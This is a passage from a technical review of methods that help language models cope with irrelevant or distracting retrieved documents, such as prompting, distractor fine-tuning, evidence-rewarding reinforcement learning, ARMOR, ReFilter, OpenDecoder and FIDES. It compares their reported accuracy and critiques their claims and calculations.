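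Despite that average, the prompt clearly helped on BBQ, the test of social bias with three answer options. It raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.0 to 12.4 points and 5.6 on average. On GPQA, the science test with four options, it helped in seven of nine but added only 1.3 points on average. The paper's conclusion that prompting fails is therefore too broad for tasks with fixed options. The same prompt might also have raised scores with nothing irrelevant in the context, but the comparison didn't include that condition.

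Lee and colleagues also tried three methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt or store notes for later problems. These helped little, partly because they sometimes discarded information the model needed.

### Training on hard distractors

Another approach is to fine-tune the model on prompts that contain irrelevant documents. *The Distracting Effect* compares several training sets built from the same 800 questions, with five passages per question. One set uses ordinary search results, another uses reranked results, and a third, the "hard" set, uses the most distracting passages the researchers could find or generate. Half of the prompts in the hard set include one relevant passage, and half include none.

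The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, split by whether the test prompt contained a relevant passage.

| Questions | None relevant: untrained | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard set | One or more relevant: untrained | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
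| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQuestions | 19.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

The hard set beat reranked results by 4 to 12 points when no passage was relevant, but did up to 4 points worse when one was. The model seems to have learned more about answering from memory when the documents were useless than about finding evidence among distractors. A fact-checker trained this way might keep its original label more often when a search returns nothing useful.

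The hard set's published gain of up to 7.5 percentage points over conventional training sets comes from a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on WebQuestions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hard set's overall advantage over the better conventional set was at most 2.6 points, and the hard set did slightly worse on PopQA. The hard set also includes a fixed share of prompts without evidence, so the difficulty of the distractors may not explain the whole gain.

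Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to making a model ignore irrelevant text. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment to each attention score. It must suppress the irrelevant tokens while keeping the relevant tokens' attention weights in the same proportion to one another. Keeping those proportions to within 5% means the relevant tokens' adjustments can differ by only about 0.05. The method Liu and colleagues propose passes the adjustments through a curve that flattens out, which keeps those for relevant tokens closer together.

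However, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain in the paper's own results. With the top five search results, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 24.7% to 40.7%, while the new method raised it to 42.9%. The results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models were trained and tested on the same sets of questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the answers.

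### Rewarding the model for finding evidence

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse in the NoisyBench experiments, lowering the average scores of both Qwen models by a relative 29 to 41%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the models losing earlier skills. Their tests range from mathematics to customer service, so they would reveal such losses more readily than a test of short factual questions.

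Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs instead of giving it examples to imitate, worked better. One version rewarded only correct final answers. The other added a reward, called RARE, for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of the model's reasoning. A second model checked that part against the correct reference.

The largest gain reported for Qwen3 4B contains an arithmetic error. With random documents, the paper gives an average of 55.5 after RARE training, up 55% from 35.7. This average is supposed to be a harmonic mean, which cannot exceed the arithmetic mean, but the arithmetic mean of the 11 scores is 51.0. Their harmonic mean is 44.7, a gain of 25%.

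Most of RARE's advantage over rewarding answers alone comes from a single reasoning test, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. Without that increase, RARE's average would be 39.4, compared with 38.1 for rewarding answers alone. The much larger Qwen3 30B scored 22.4 on the same test with the same training.

With distractors, RARE raised the average score of Qwen3 4B from 24.6 to 33.4 and that of Qwen3 30B from 41.6 to 44.4. The paper reports a 306% gain for DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, but this figure is again inflated because the harmonic mean is sensitive to scores near zero. The model's arithmetic mean still rose substantially, from 26.8 to 42.4.

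BBQ allows a comparison of all these methods on a task with fixed options. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and added text | No remedy | Prompt | Supervised training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, random document | 91.0 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, distractor | 68.7 | 72.1 | 45.4 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| R1 Distill 8B, random document | 52.6 | 65.0 | 74.0 | 45.0 | 64.0 |
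| R1 Distill 8B, distractor | 61.0 | 69.8 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, random document | 90.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 | 90.8 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, distractor | 74.4 | 81.4 | 61.1 | 76.9 | 80.1 |

The prompt gave the best result in four of the six rows and required no training. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the 11 tests average only about 250 examples each. For a classifier, these results suggest trying better instructions before reinforcement learning.

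### Training each skill separately

ARMOR combines selective search, filtering and training. Supervised training first teaches the model to break a question into steps, decide at each step whether to search, label the documents by usefulness, and answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the search decision, the labeling and the answering one at a time. A scheduler favors the skill whose reward is changing the most.

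On the three question sets, Qwen3 1.7B's average rose from 38.9% with ordinary retrieval to 52.2% after the first stage and 63.9% after the second. Llama 3.2 3B's average rose from 41.9% to 49.6% and then 62.5%. Training the skills in a rigid order left the Qwen model at only 33.5%, so the scheduling matters.

The advantage was smaller on HotpotQA, the only dataset that ARMOR hadn't used for training. Qwen3 1.7B scored 57.7% with ARMOR and 55.4% with IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching. Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.9% with ARMOR and 60.1% with IRCoT.

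Wang and colleagues also varied how many of five documents were irrelevant. ARMOR still scored 69% when four were irrelevant, while the other methods' scores fell steeply. As in the RGB test, the irrelevant documents replaced useful ones, so missing evidence also affects these scores. The researchers caution that results on general-knowledge questions may overstate how well ARMOR would work in specialized fields.

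### Weighting documents inside the model

Some methods change how much each document influences the model's calculations. *ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) keeps the documents out of the prompt. A separate encoder turns their text into lists of numbers, and a filter weights each token based on the question. The system then adds the weighted sum to the language model's internal state.

ReFilter is one of the few remedies tested on tasks with fixed labels. The table shows accuracy in percent on two biomedical tests, PubMedQA and yes-or-no questions from BioASQ.

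| Model | PubMedQA: no documents | Ordinary retrieval | ReFilter | BioASQ: no documents | Ordinary retrieval | ReFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.8 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.0 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 80.7 |

ReFilter beat ordinary retrieval in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.9 points. Some or all of this gain may come from extra training rather than from ignoring irrelevant text, because ReFilter's filter and encoder had been trained on 150,000 general examples and the ordinary system had no extra training. In a test limited to general question answering, Chen and colleagues replaced a third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with irrelevant passages, and ReFilter's accuracy fell the least of the methods tested.

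In *OpenDecoder*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) feed the documents' relevance scores into the model's attention calculation and train the model to use them. They report better results than ordinary retrieval on five question-answering tests with noisy documents. They suggest that the model will rely on its own knowledge when every document scores low. However, the method divides each score by the highest one, so scores of 0.2 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.5, as 0.8 and 0.4 would, and the divided scores don't show whether every document originally scored low.

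Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, leave the model unchanged and adjust its output. The program runs the model with and without the documents, then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

final score = (1 + α) × (score with documents) − α × (score without documents)

FIDES uses a larger weight α for tokens where the two runs differ more. On PopQA with Llama 3 8B, adding 50% random documents lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with FIDES, 12.8 points with ordinary retrieval, and 14.1 points with CAD, an older method with a fixed α.

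Because α is always at least 0.1, FIDES puts the final score further from the no-document score than ordinary retrieval would. The formula therefore can't fall back on the model's memory when documents are irrelevant, although Yu and colleagues suggest that it does. FIDES may have helped because the useful documents still in the prompt favored the right answer and the formula strengthened their effect.

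The same formula could reduce a classifier's accuracy when all its documents are irrelevant. Suppose a fact-checker scores FALSE 2.0 above TRUE without documents, and 1.0 above TRUE after reading a passage about the pool's history. With an α of 0.5, the formula shrinks the lead to 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.5. With any α above 1, the label flips to TRUE. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't filter poor search results and can follow false evidence. FIDES also takes about twice as much computation as ordinary retrieval.
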